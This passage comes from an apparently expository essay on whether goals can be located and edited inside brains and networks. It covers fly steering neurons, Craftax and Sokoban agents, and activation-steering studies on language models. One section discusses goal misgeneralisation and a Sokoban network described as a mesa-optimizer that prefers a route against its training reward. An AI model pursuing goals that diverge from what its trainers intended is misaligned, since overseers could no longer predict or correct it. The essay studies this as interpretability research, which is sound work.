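H is the fly's heading and G its goal angle, while H₀ and G₀ are the heading and goal angle to which that neuron responds most strongly. The number d, fitted at 0.63, sets the strength of the goal input relative to the heading input. The function f turns the sum into a firing rate in spikes per second:

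f(x) = 29.23 × log(1 + exp[2.17(x − 0.7)]).

Each neuron's firing rate stays close to zero for low sums of its inputs and rises steeply for high ones. The model adds up the rates of the twelve left neurons and the twelve right neurons separately, and the fly turns towards the side with the larger total.

Suppose the goal angle is 0° and the fly is heading 60° to the right of it. One pair of neurons responds most strongly to a goal of −15°, so the goal contributes 0.63 × cos 15° = 0.61 to each. The left neuron responds most strongly to a heading of 67.5°, and the right neuron to −67.5°. The fly's heading therefore adds cos(−7.5°) = 0.99 to the left neuron and cos(127.5°) = −0.61 to the right one. The sums are 1.60 and 0.00, which give firing rates of about 61 and 6 spikes per second. Over all twelve pairs, the totals are about 224 on the left and 109 on the right, so the fly turns left, towards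 its goal. At a heading of 0°, the totals are equal and the turning signal disappears. If the goal angle changed to 120° with the heading still at 60°, the right total would be larger and the fly would turn right.

The model accounted for 95% of the variation in the neurons' average firing rates, but only about 30% of the variation from moment to moment. The researchers also tested it by stimulating PFL3 neurons on one side of the brain. The flies turned towards that side in 92% of trials.

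Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, independently reached much the same account of the PFL3 neurons. They compare the circuit to a servomechanism, a device that keeps something pointing at a set angle by measuring the error and correcting it. A simple servomechanism can get stuck pointing exactly the wrong way, because the correction falls to zero there as well as at the set angle. Flies don't seem to have this problem. They turn quickly when facing away from their goal, and the study found that another group of neurons, PFL2, is most active then and increases the speed of turning.

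This is close to the cybernetic account of goals described earlier, with FC2 activity as the reference signal, EPG activity as the perception and the PFL3 neurons as the comparator. For anyone who accepts that account, the FC2 signal is a good candidate for a goal.

### Rotating the fly and moving its goal

As in the thermostat example, the response alone does not show which of the two signals has changed. Mussells Pires and colleagues separated them by making the bar jump 90° around the screen, which to the fly was like suddenly being rotated. They held the bar still for two seconds and then let the fly's turns control it again.

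On average, the EPG bump moved by about 90° with the apparent rotation, while the FC2 bump stayed where it was. The fly then turned back towards its original course, matching its heading to the FC2 signal, as it should if that signal is directive. A signal that only recorded the fly's current heading should have moved with the EPG bump.

For this comparison, the researchers wanted to be sure that the fly's goal had not changed, so they used only jumps after which the fly returned to within 30° of its previous heading. This rule and some further requirements left 7% of the trials. The rule risks circularity, because it selects cases in which the fly behaved as if its goal were fixed. But when the researchers dropped both this rule and the requirement that the fly had been walking a steady course, they could use 59% of the trials, and the results were generally the same.

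Flies often don't correct their course after a jump. Westeinde and colleagues' analysis of corrected jumps covers only 157 of 701 jumps of 90° and 91 of 624 jumps of 180°. They suggest that the brain adjusts the strength of the inputs to the PFL neurons, and that this may alter the animal's "commitment" to a remembered goal. In their model, weak inputs correct errors slowly and very strong ones can make the fly overshoot. If they are right, a goal angle determines where the fly would turn but not how hard it will try to get back on course, so an experimenter could change the angle without changing the commitment.

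Mussells Pires and colleagues then edited the goal signal in flies whose FC2 neurons had a light-sensitive protein that made them fire in response to light. They aimed a laser for 30 seconds at a time at one of two places in the fan-shaped body, the part of the central complex where the FC2 bump moves. The two places were about half the fan-shaped body's width apart, so the model predicted goal angles about 180° apart. In 16 flies, the average headings for the two places differed by 166°. Ten control flies without the protein did not show this effect.

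Stimulating PFL3 neurons on the left makes the fly turn left, more or less whatever direction it is facing. FC2 stimulation, by contrast, made the fly settle on a heading. If it had just pushed the fly in one direction, the fly should have gone round in circles. The same FC2 edit has to produce a left turn from some starting directions, a right turn from others, and no turn once the fly is facing the goal direction.

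The experimenters could set the difference between a fly's two headings, but they could not choose either heading in advance. Each fly's compass has its own offset from the bar, so stimulating the same place in the brain sent different flies in different directions. Flies that were standing still took longer to reach the expected heading, or were less likely to reach it at all, so the signal seems to guide walking more than start it.

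Stimulating one part of the fan-shaped body also reduced FC2 activity elsewhere, most strongly in the parts furthest away. The researchers suggest that this limits the fly to one goal angle at a time. That would be a simple version of the unity Shea asks for.

The stimulation does not show that the fly adopted the new goal as its own. The laser kept the edit in place for the whole 30 seconds, much as the maze experimenters renewed their edit at every step. The researchers didn't analyse what the flies did between stimulations, because even the weak laser used for imaging seemed to activate some of the neurons. They also doubt that the fly stores its goal in FC2 activity. The bump sometimes drifted while the fly's longer-term course stayed the same, so the goal may be stored elsewhere, perhaps in the strength of the connections onto FC2 neurons. In that case the laser may have overridden the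 stored goal without rewriting it.

Another experiment by Mussells Pires and colleagues shows that flies can keep a goal of their own without a continuing signal. The researchers blew air at each fly for 30 seconds from a fixed direction relative to the bar, and the fly walked into the wind. They then turned off the air and made the bar jump 180°. The flies typically turned back to the direction the wind had come from, and some did this for all six wind directions tested.

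When the researchers silenced the EPG neurons, the flies still turned into the wind while it blew but no longer returned to its direction after it stopped. Following the wind, which is a response to a present signal, therefore depends on a different process from following a remembered direction. Following the remembered direction is persistence in a stronger sense than anything in the maze experiments, because the fly had to recover from a disturbance after the cue had gone.

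The PFL3 neurons were involved in this task too. The researchers disabled about ten of the 24 in each fly, and on average these flies held between 0.55 and 1.33 fewer of the six directions than the controls. This small effect is about the size the model predicts, because the remaining neurons can still steer the fly towards some goals.

### A goal that changes as the fly follows a smell

The goal angle matters more when following it leads to something, such as a food smell. Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (2026), in *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, had hungry flies walk in the dark with a constant wind as their only outside guide to direction. Whenever a fly was inside an imaginary corridor 50 mm wide, the researchers added the smell of cider vinegar to the air. The flies followed one edge of the corridor, leaving the smell after about five seconds on average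 and then finding their way back to it.

Outside the corridor, nothing the flies could smell or feel pointed to the way back, yet they returned by more direct paths than a random search would produce. They also followed corridors at 45° or 90° to the wind, where walking upwind would have taken them away from the corridor. In one test, the researchers let flies track a corridor at 45° for ten minutes, then removed it while each fly was outside. The flies kept walking for hundreds of millimetres in the direction that had previously taken them back. They didn't search around the place where they had last met the smell, so they seem to have remembered a direction but not a location.

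Recordings from six flies suggest that FC2 neurons carry this remembered direction. While a fly was in the smell and as it left, the FC2 bump matched its current heading. The bump then shifted towards the edge of the corridor, and several seconds later the fly turned that way. The delay was similar to the one Mussells Pires and colleagues saw after stimulating FC2 neurons. Silencing FC2 neurons made the flies worse at returning, which the stimulation experiment alone could not have shown.

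The word "goal" doesn't fit everything FC2 neurons do. When a fly is in the odor, their activity follows its heading, and Siliciano and colleagues found no sign that it represents the direction in which the fly will leave. In the steering model, a goal that matches the current heading produces no turn, so other processes would take over. The researchers suggest that the fly might then walk upwind by reflex. FC2 neurons could therefore sometimes hold a target and at other times have no particular influence on steering.

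The flies also revised the remembered direction. After they had tracked a corridor slanting one way, most failed to follow a second corridor slanting the other way. The researchers then gave some flies a single session in which the smell appeared only when they walked in the direction needed to enter the second corridor, and these flies became significantly better at following it. Sessions that rewarded the original direction made no difference.

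In another experiment, flies tracked a corridor for ten minutes and then received the same sequence of smells again, regardless of where they walked. At first they kept heading in the direction that had led back to the corridor. As more smells arrived at moments unrelated to their movements, they went back to walking upwind. This result resembles what happens when animals get a reward whether or not they act, and it suggests that the flies are sensitive to whether their actions bring about the smell.

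Siliciano and colleagues' model offers a simpler explanation that works as well. When a fly in the model enters the smell, it combines its stored direction with its current heading and stores the result. If the fly always enters from a similar direction, the stored direction becomes reliable, but if its heading varies widely when smells arrive, the headings cancel out. The model reproduces the loss of direction without representing what causes the smell, so that loss does not show that flies have beliefs about what their actions do.

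### What chooses the angle?

All these systems need something to supply the goal signal. In the agent built by Banino and colleagues, the designers wrote a rule that stores the current grid code when the agent reaches the goal. The agent learned how to use the stored code, but not which places were worth treating as goals. Training gave it a standing tendency to go to whatever place the stored code represents, and replacing that code with a fake one did not change the tendency.

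Less is known about where the fly's goal angle comes from. During a long straight walk, the angle seems arbitrary. After the wind stops, it comes from the remembered wind direction, and near a smell, from the directions in which the fly previously entered the smell. Siliciano and colleagues suggest that the brain stores these entry directions in adjustable connections between neurons that respond to smells and neurons that represent directions. Westeinde and colleagues note that dozens of cell types have the right anatomy to represent a goal. Dan, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *A neural circuit architecture for rapid learning in goal-directed navigation*, propose that flies build their goals on top of the compass signal. This is difficult in a new place because the fly has to learn the goal and the compass signal at once.

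The comparison circuit does not choose the goal. Mitchell and Webb (2026), in *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits*, worked out five rules for building such circuits and tested them in simulation. They gave each circuit a goal angle that drifted at random, and the simulated animal kept turning to follow it. Even a deliberately irregular circuit with four compass neurons, three goal neurons and five steering neurons could do this after the researchers tuned its connection strengths.

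The simulation clearly illustrates the deflationist view. The circuit steers towards any angle it receives, including angles that lead nowhere, and it would be odd to say that it wanted to follow a random walk. On this view, the laser in the fly's brain, like the random numbers in the simulation, only supplied an angle to steer towards.

The circuit supports the selection claim, at least for turning. It turns the fly left or right, whichever brings its heading closer to the goal angle, so the turn depends on both the heading and the goal. This is a function of two inputs, as the conditioning reading holds, but the inputs have different roles, like a thermostat's setting and the room's temperature. It is therefore reasonable to call the FC2 signal a target. The case for this is stronger than the case for channel 55 in the maze network, because experimenters have recorded the fly's target and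 its perception separately.

The selection is also quite limited, because an angle contains no information about walls or distance. A fly that strictly followed one would get stuck behind some walls, like the stepper in the grid example. If flies can plan detours, something else must be changing the angle as they go.

The comparison circuit mostly moves the dispute about wanting to the question of what sets the goal angle, but that question is more specific. Suppose a fly has learned the direction back to a smell of vinegar, and an experimenter then feeds it until it is full or makes the smell unpleasant while it is outside the corridor. If the FC2 bump still pointed towards the corridor and the fly still went back, the stored direction would look like a habit, or at least like something unaffected by the smell's value. If the bump stopped pointing there before the fly had met the smell again,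 the smell's value would be affecting whatever sets the angle.

A third possible result is that the bump might keep pointing towards the corridor while the fly ignored it. That would fit Westeinde and colleagues' idea that the brain can adjust commitment separately from direction. In that case, an experimenter who edited only the angle would have changed where the fly was prepared to go, but not what made going there worthwhile.

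## Game-playing agents in which goals were hard to find or edit

Researchers could replace a target signal in the maze network, the artificial navigator and the fly, but they have had less success finding similar signals in other game-playing agents. One agent seemed to have no editable goal among its activations. Another made detailed plans, but there was no obvious way to change their goal.

### Looking for an agent's next goal

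*Searching for Goals* and *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* both describe Tom Bush's attempt to apply Wentworth's idea of retargeting a search to a small agent. The agent played Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft that rewards players for achievements in fighting monsters, gathering resources and crafting tools. The agent was a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, with about 5 million weights. Bush trained it for a billion steps.

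He chose Craftax because it seemed likely to encourage planning. To make a pickaxe, for example, the player needs a crafting table, which requires wood. An agent that worked towards the pickaxe would have to pursue the wood and the table first, and it might keep track of its current goal in its activations.

Bush trained probes on the activations to predict the next achievement the agent would complete, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were probes he trained on the raw observation alone. A player's surroundings and inventory usually make it clear what to do next. Bush concluded that the activations contained no additional information about goals. He also steered the agent with the probes' vectors, but this did not make it pursue other goals.

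The probe result on its own is weak evidence against an internal goal, because the maze network would probably have failed the same test. The cheese is visible in the image, so a probe trained on the pixels should find it about as well as a probe trained on channel 55. Yet editing channel 55 redirected the agent. Bush's probes also predicted events, not goals. If an agent set out to mine iron and picked up wood on the way, the correct prediction for "next item gathered" would be wood.

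The failed steering is more informative because it tested whether the agent used these variables to choose its actions. But it tested only the vectors that the probes had learned.

### Copying weights from retrained agents

Bush then looked for goals in the weights. He made copies of the trained agent and trained each for another 50 million steps with a reward for only one thing, such as killing cows, making torches or placing stone on water. He penalised weight changes during this training, then copied only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights (0.01% to 1%) was enough to make the original earn as much of the new reward as the retrained copy.

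The same weights tended to change whenever Bush repeated the training with the same reward. The overlap was substantial, whereas five runs that each changed 25,000 weights at random would be expected to have practically none in common. The weights for hunting zombies also overlapped with those for hunting skeletons, which requires similar skills. When he copied the weights for two rewards at once, the agent mostly pursued both.

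These weights might be used to evaluate actions by how well they serve a goal, in which case copying them would make one goal count for more. Or the agent might have many simple rules, such as "mine coal when it is nearby", and copying the weights might strengthen the relevant rules. The agent would gather more coal under either explanation, so we can't tell from its rewards which is correct.

Bush considers the result inconclusive, but he thinks the agent's behaviour probably comes from immediate associations rather than long-term planning. He therefore describes the agent as having "goal-conditioned reflexes" that are at least partly retargetable, without retargetable long-horizon reasoning. His caution seems right, because reflexes explain what he saw, but he did not test the altered agents on a task that reflexes should fail, such as getting past the wall that stops the stepper in the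 grid example.

Copying weights is also less flexible than editing a goal vector. Mini and colleagues could mark any open square in a maze as the goal without training the network to go there. Bush had to train an agent on each new reward before he knew which weights to copy. He found sets of weights for particular goals, but no common variable that he could set to any goal he chose.

*Looking for goal representations in an RL agent*, a smaller project, leaves a similar ambiguity. The author repeatedly switched an agent's reward between picking up a blue key and picking up a purple one. Early on, the agent needed more than one training phase to do well at either task. Later it could switch within a single phase, reaching an average reward of about 0.9 to 0.95 out of a maximum near 1. The author guessed that the network had a modular representation of its goal, but had not yet located one.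 Retraining might also have been quick because both tasks involved the same movement and obstacle avoidance, so only the response to the two colours had to change.

### Planning in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target square. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Two groups of researchers studied agents with the same network design. The network runs its three layers three times before each move and carries memory from one move to the next. Nobody gave these agents a model of the game or a search procedure.

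Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it. Unlike the Craftax probes, these did far better than probes trained on the raw observation. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait before its first move. If a new wall blocked a route, the network planned another.

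In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how a network of this design plans its moves. Of its 96 channels, 59 record planned movements. For example, a high value at a square in one of these channels means that a box on that square will move right. The network's filters extend each route one square at a time. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and weaken it until another route can take over. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%.

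This supports the selection claim, because the network selects its pushes by computing routes to the targets. It is also much better evidence of planning than anyone has found in the maze network.

### Editing a plan without changing its purpose

To test whether the agent used its plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which it could walk a short or a long way to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They edited the activations to mark the short route as unused and to point the agent or the box towards the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Depending on the layer, edits to the agent's route succeeded 90.1% to 98.8% of the time, and edits to the box's route succeeded 56.2% to 80.6% of the time. Edits using vectors from untrained probes had average success rates of at most 33.7%.

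In every successful case, the agent still put all the boxes on targets, so the edit had changed only how it reached that goal.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on standard levels. They trained probes for several variables and edited the activations to change each variable. The table gives each probe's F1 score (an accuracy measure that penalises false alarms and missed cases) and how often an edit had the intended effect. The best-case figures count a success if any of the alternatives they tried worked.

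| Variable | Probe's F1 score | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction a box will move | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction the agent will move | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The edits worked best on the plan for the boxes and worst on the next target to fill, which was the variable closest to a goal. Even the box edits tended to fail if they would have left a box stuck against a wall. When the researchers stopped imposing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

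Taufeeque and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for this than the agent holding on to its goal while someone interferes with its plans. They edited only one square at a time, so the activations for other squares still contained the old plan and may have contradicted the edit. The network also receives the real board as input at every step, which would help it recover.

### Why the target stayed the same

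In his Craftax write-up, Bush says the Sokoban environment makes retargeting infeasible. The likely reason is that Sokoban has only one kind of task. Every training level required the agent to put boxes on targets, so the network never needed a variable to specify what to do with them.

Taufeeque and colleagues found eight channels in the network that mainly mark target squares. Moving a mark there might send a box to the wrong square, much as editing channel 55 moved the apparent cheese, but the network would still be taking boxes to whatever was marked as a target. That tendency seems to come from its weights, which start routes at boxes and targets and extend them until they meet.

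Bush and colleagues found that the network planned routes even in levels where they had removed the agent, leaving nothing to push the boxes. They take this as evidence that the network searches for ways to connect boxes with targets. It could also suggest that the sight of boxes and targets triggers planning whether or not the planning serves a purpose.

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and argue that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning. In one experiment, its preferences differed from the training reward. They started the network with two unfinished routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each two squares short of the target. Training had penalized the agent 0.1 points per step, which favours the shorter route, but the network chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares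 short, the network chose the shorter one.

The network apparently prefers whichever route connects first. In ordinary puzzles that is usually the shortest, because routes grow one square at a time. This preference is a good candidate for a standing goal, or part of one, but it comes from how the filters extend routes. No activation represents it, so there is nothing to overwrite while the network runs.

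Planning and an editable goal can therefore occur separately. Researchers could edit the maze network's target, but there is little evidence that the network compares routes. The Sokoban network does compare routes, but researchers have found no variable that would give it a different task. Wentworth's proposal requires a system that both plans and can be retargeted.

### Goals that depend on the surroundings

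The agent with several keys played Heist, where it had to collect up to three keys in a fixed order (blue, green, red) to open locks before reaching a gem. Researchers found that the same channels responded to all three keys and the gem, at different levels of activation.

They then put the agent in a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks. Without any change to its activations, it took the blue key first in 93% of runs. When they added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it took the green key first in 94%. When they subtracted 5.8 instead, it went to the red key in 52%. The agent could still find its way around the maze. Steering of the kind Mini and colleagues used was much less effective.

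The researchers attribute this to the way activations change during a game. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start to −0.8 as the agent collected the objects. Raising all the activations may therefore make the network respond as if the agent had already collected the blue key. If so, the edit changes the network's record of progress through the game, which is closer to a belief than to a goal. But this doesn't explain why lowering the activations favours the red key, which comes last. The researchers also could not easily predict which activation values would lead the agent to which object.

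Another edit worked more reliably. Strongly negative activations seemed to mark the parts of the maze the agent still had to visit. When the researchers set these activations to zero in three arms of the cross, the agent always went to the fourth. It avoided the other three whatever object they contained, so the activations seem to represent places rather than particular keys.

In Heist, the stage of the game helps to determine the target. In the maze network, the distances to the cheese and the corner seemed to do the same. *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* (Dorn, Alex and Krueger, 2023) proposes a similar explanation for goal misgeneralisation, which *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes from failures in which an agent does nothing sensible. Dorn and colleagues trained agents in a simple environment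 where an explicit input could specify some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of goals, and the paper suggests that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues, as if they were an extra input.

If features of the situation fix the target g, we can write g = c(s), where c is the rule that picks a target for each situation. The policy π(a | s, g) then becomes

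π(a | s, c(s)),

which depends only on s. The network might compute c(s) as a separate variable, and then an experimenter could overwrite it. It might equally go straight from the situation to an action, with no such variable anywhere. Its behaviour in normal play would be the same either way. If c is a simple rule, a probe trained on the observation could also predict the target as well as one trained on the activations, which may be what happened in Craftax.

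Someone can nearly always find a feature that explains a choice after the agent has made it, so an account based on implicit conditioning needs to predict choices in advance. Mini and colleagues' regression on distances did this to some extent. Dorn and colleagues report that their agents' choices were often inexplicable, so for now implicit conditioning is more of a hypothesis than a finding.

### What a failed probe or edit can show

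A failed edit may reflect the method more than the network. Bush and colleagues added a probe's vector to the activations once. Taufeeque and colleagues found that they needed a more precise edit to see effects on difficult levels. They added as much of the probe's vector p to the activations h as it took to raise the probe's score, h·p, to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖².

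Suppose the score is 4, the squared length of p is 2, and α is 30. Adding p once raises the score only to 6, whereas this formula adds 13p and raises it to 30. An experimenter who only tried adding p once might conclude that the network didn't use the variable.

A probe can also learn the wrong vector. In the 2024 study, edits to the agent's direction of movement worked in only 20.7% of cases, even by the best-case measure. When Taufeeque and colleagues later edited the relevant channels of the same network directly, the figure was 53.2%. They think the probes had given weight to channels that merely correlated with the agent's movements. The 2024 study found no mechanism for choosing between plans, but Taufeeque and colleagues found filters that let the strongest route suppress the others.

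A failed probe or edit can't show that a network has no goal, or even no editable goal, but it can be evidence against a specific hypothesis, such as that the Sokoban network chooses its pushes using the "next box" variable that the probe read. The Sokoban failure carries some weight because the same method worked on box directions in the same network.

The Craftax study had no such check, since none of its probe vectors redirected the agent. Researchers could add one by training a similar agent that receives its goal as an explicit input, then trying to retarget it with probe vectors alone. If the vectors failed there too, we would learn little about the Craftax agent from the original result. If they worked, we would have much better reason to think that the Craftax agent had no comparable variable to edit.

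## Edits to language models that change a state or only push the answer

Researchers can misinterpret a successful edit, just as they can a failed one. Suppose a language model is adding a column of numbers and its running total is 12. An experimenter changes some activations, the next number is 5, and the model writes 25 instead of 17. The edit may have changed the stored total to 20, or it may only have pushed the model towards writing "25". To find out, the experimenter can repeat the edit with 7 as the next number. The model should write 27 if the edit changed the total, but still write 25 if the edit only pushed the answer.

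### Editing one stored value

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) ran a test of this kind on language models with about 7 billion weights. They trained the models to follow a sequence of moves through eight states and write down the state after each move. In one version of the task, the states behave like the quaternions ±1, ±i, ±j and ±k, numbers whose product depends on their order, so ij = k but ji = −k. Each move multiplies the current state on the left by i, j, −i or −j. Starting from 1, the moves j and then i lead to k, while i and then j lead to −k. The model can get the letter right by counting moves, but it has to track their order to get the sign right. The other version uses the symmetries of a square, where the result of combining moves also depends on their order.

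The researchers edited the sign in the model's activations. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and compute separate activations for each token. The main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, wrote the sign as its own token. For each state, the researchers averaged the activations at that token in layer 12 of 28. To change k to −k, they added the difference between the two averages, keeping only the part in a small set of directions that distinguish the signs. They call the part of the activations in these directions a register. They did not change the written text, so it still showed k.

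The sign of the next state then matched the edited state in 80% of cases in the quaternion version and 91% in the other version. The same kind of edit in random directions or outside the register produced a match about 2% of the time.

Two further controls tested whether the edit had supplied a state or an answer. From −k, the move i leads to j and the move j leads to −i, so the correct sign depends on the move. An edit that only pushed the model towards a minus sign would succeed after one move and fail after the other. When Shih and colleagues kept the edited state and swapped the move, the model's answer usually changed with the move. The model gave the answer for the actual move more often than the answer for the alternative move, by 57 percentage points in the quaternion version and 68 in the other.

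For the other control, the researchers copied the register from a real run in which the model was in the state −k but about to make a different move that led to the opposite sign. If the copied activations had contained the answer from that run, the model should have repeated it. Instead, it followed the current move in 80% of cases and the old answer in 20%. In the other version of the task, the figures were 90% and 10%.

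These controls can't distinguish a model that applies each move to the edited state from one that works out the original answer and reverses it, because reversing the sign of one state reverses the sign of every later state, whatever the moves are. The difference may not matter much, since a move can only keep or reverse the sign, but a stored state with more than two possible values would allow a stricter test.

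The register came from training the model to write down its intermediate states. Shih and colleagues tried the same edit on the original model and on a copy trained on the same sequences to write only the final answer. The edit did no better than chance in either model, although a probe could read the current sign perfectly in both. The main result also held in a second model, Mistral-7B, after the full training, with matches of 93% and 94%.

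The edit also affected later steps. In a separate test, the model wrote its own record of the states, and the researchers kept only the runs where this record was correct up to the edit. The next sign matched the edited state in 66% of these runs in the quaternion version and 90% in the other version. The 66% result was just below the 70% threshold the researchers had set in advance. The final answers matched in 72% and 85% of runs, respectively. This is only limited evidence of persistence, because once the model has written a next state that fits the edit, it can work out the later states from its own text.

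The study is strong evidence that an edit can change a value that a language model computes with, and it rules out the idea that such edits can only make certain words more likely. But the register holds the state of a task, not a goal. It records the current position in the sequence, and the model has no reason to prefer one state to another. The whole result is therefore consistent with the conditioning reading, since the next sign depends on a represented input. A comparable experiment on a goal would write a new target into the network, change the effects of its actions, and test for counterfactual flexibility.

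### Function vectors

Shih and colleagues contrast the register with function vectors, which are averages of activations that make a model perform a task. To build one for English-to-Spanish translation, researchers write prompts with ten examples, such as "dog" paired with "perro" and "cat" with "gato", followed by a new word. They also write versions that shuffle the Spanish words among the English ones, so the examples no longer show the task. They then identify the attention heads (components that move information from one token to another) that do most to restore the right answer in the shuffled prompts. The function vector is the average output of these heads over many correct prompts. Adding it to a shuffled prompt can make the model translate.

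The researchers first tried a function vector on the quaternion task. It produced the intended next state in 64% of new examples, fairly close to the register edit's 80%. But its change was more than twice as large as the register edit's, and only 6% to 13% of it (measured by squared length) lay in the register. Evidently, two edits can produce similar answers through mostly different changes.

The researchers next asked whether a function vector puts a model into the state it is normally in when it performs the task. If so, copying the activation from a correct prompt into a shuffled one should work. The function vector should also work when its length is no greater than the natural difference between the two prompts' activations. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on changing verbs from present to past tense and Llama-3.1-8B on translating into Spanish, with 64 new prompts for each model.

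They measured how much each edit raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. The table gives this as a fraction of the rise from copying the correct prompt's activations at the chosen layer and every later layer.

| Edit to the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct activation copied at one layer | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.01 | 0.02 |
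| Function vector at full size | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Another task's vector, at the same full size | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random direction, at the same full size | 0.18 | −0.32 |

The full-size vectors were 77 times as large as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. At natural size they had almost no effect, and the model's own activation from a correct prompt had almost none either. At full size, the effect in Llama was specific to the right vector, but in Qwen a vector built for another task worked at least as well.

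The researchers also tested whether the model turns this large push into a task state of its own. For 14 function vectors across four tasks, they added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving in place whatever the layers in between had computed from it. The task-specific effect disappeared in every case unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, at about layer 22 or later in Qwen and layer 18 or later in Llama. The layers in between had apparently not built a lasting state that could sustain the effect without the vector.

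These results favour the conditioning reading fairly strongly for the two settings in the table. A vector that seems to give the model a task may only be a large push that the answer depends on. But Shih and colleagues tested only one task and layer per model, chosen from settings where steering worked well. They also edited only the last token of the prompt, so the model may store the task at earlier tokens or spread it over several layers.

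An edit's large size doesn't by itself show that it only pushes the answer. The maze edit also used a value above the channel's normal range, yet the agent often went to whichever square the researchers marked. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, give a similar example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic. They used a tool that breaks activations down into "features", patterns that often correspond to recognisable concepts. When they replaced the features for "antonym" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model gave synonyms in French and Chinese as well as in English. They had to use six times the natural strength, but the model still applied the new operation to the word in the prompt and answered in the prompt's language.

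### What does a steering vector control?

Researchers usually name a steering vector after the behaviour they built it to produce. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, tested whether the name is accurate by comparing each vector with one built in the same way for a rival behaviour. They used two ethical theories, Kantian deontology, in which the rightness of an act depends on the rule the person is acting on, and act utilitarianism, in which it depends on how much welfare results. To build each vector, they subtracted the activations for a neutral instruction from those for an instruction to apply the theory.

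Another language model then scored every response from 0 to 1 for how far it applied each theory. Let K(v) and U(v) be the Kantian and utilitarian scores of a response under vector v. The specificity of the two vectors is

½ [K(v_K) − K(v_U) + U(v_U) − U(v_K)],

where v_K is the Kantian vector and v_U the utilitarian one. If both vectors raise both scores by 0.2, each looks successful when tested alone, but the specificity is 0.

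Xu and Sun tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on eight new moral dilemmas. When they asked for a theory in the prompt, that theory's score rose and the other's fell. But the two vectors changed both scores in much the same way. Even at the higher of two strengths, their effects differed by at most a few hundredths of a point on either score, and 5% to 33% of the paired responses were identical. The main result held on 24 more dilemmas.

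The vectors were interchangeable because they were nearly the same. If we write them as s + d and s − d, where s is what they share and d is what separates them, d makes up only 5% to 8% of each vector's squared length. The rest seems to be a general request to apply some ethical theory. The same method produced distinct vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, which share less, so a steering vector can pass this test. Xu and Sun used language models as judges, and their two judges agreed only weakly on the Kantian score, but the finding that the responses were identical doesn't depend on any judge.

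This is a strong reason not to trust a goal vector's label, though it isn't evidence that goal vectors don't exist. A vector labeled "pursue X" might only make a model more purposeful in general. The maze and fly experiments are less open to this doubt because researchers made the same kind of edit for several targets, and the agent or fly went in different directions.

A different problem is that many vectors may have the same effect. Suppose an output depends on two activations x and y as 3x + y. Adding 1 to x raises the output by 3. Adding 2 to x and subtracting 3 from y also raises it by 3, so the output can't show which vector the network itself uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove a general version of this. Near a given activation, they approximate the change in the output as αJv, where v is the steering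 vector, α its strength, and J a matrix of the output's sensitivity to each activation. If v₀ is a vector for which Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv,

and v + v₀ works exactly as well as v. When J has such directions, as it often does in large networks, infinitely many vectors have the same effect.

The proof covers only small edits, for which the approximation holds. Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested real models and found that adding random perpendicular vectors usually made little difference to traits such as politeness. In one case, two vectors for sentiment had similar effects although they pointed in nearly opposite directions. Two vectors that both did very little would also have similar effects, so this result is less striking than it seems.

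Non-identifiability doesn't favour either reading of an edit that works, but it does mean that researchers shouldn't assume a vector that redirects a model is the model's own representation of a target. They need evidence from inside the network. Shih and colleagues found such evidence in the quaternion task, where one attention link carries the stored sign forward to the next state. Blocking that link removed 94% of the edit's effect.

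Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, offer some support for the goal reading. They built vectors for behaviours such as using emojis or mentioning dogs. Vectors built from activations at the end of a prompt requesting the behaviour, just before the model answered, had an average success rate of 48%, compared with about 20% for vectors built from activations in answers that already showed the behaviour. The useful signal therefore seems to concern what the model is about to do more than what it has done, as we would expect of a directive representation. The support is weak, however, because a model can be about to write an emoji without pursuing any further outcome.

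### Replacing a planned rhyme

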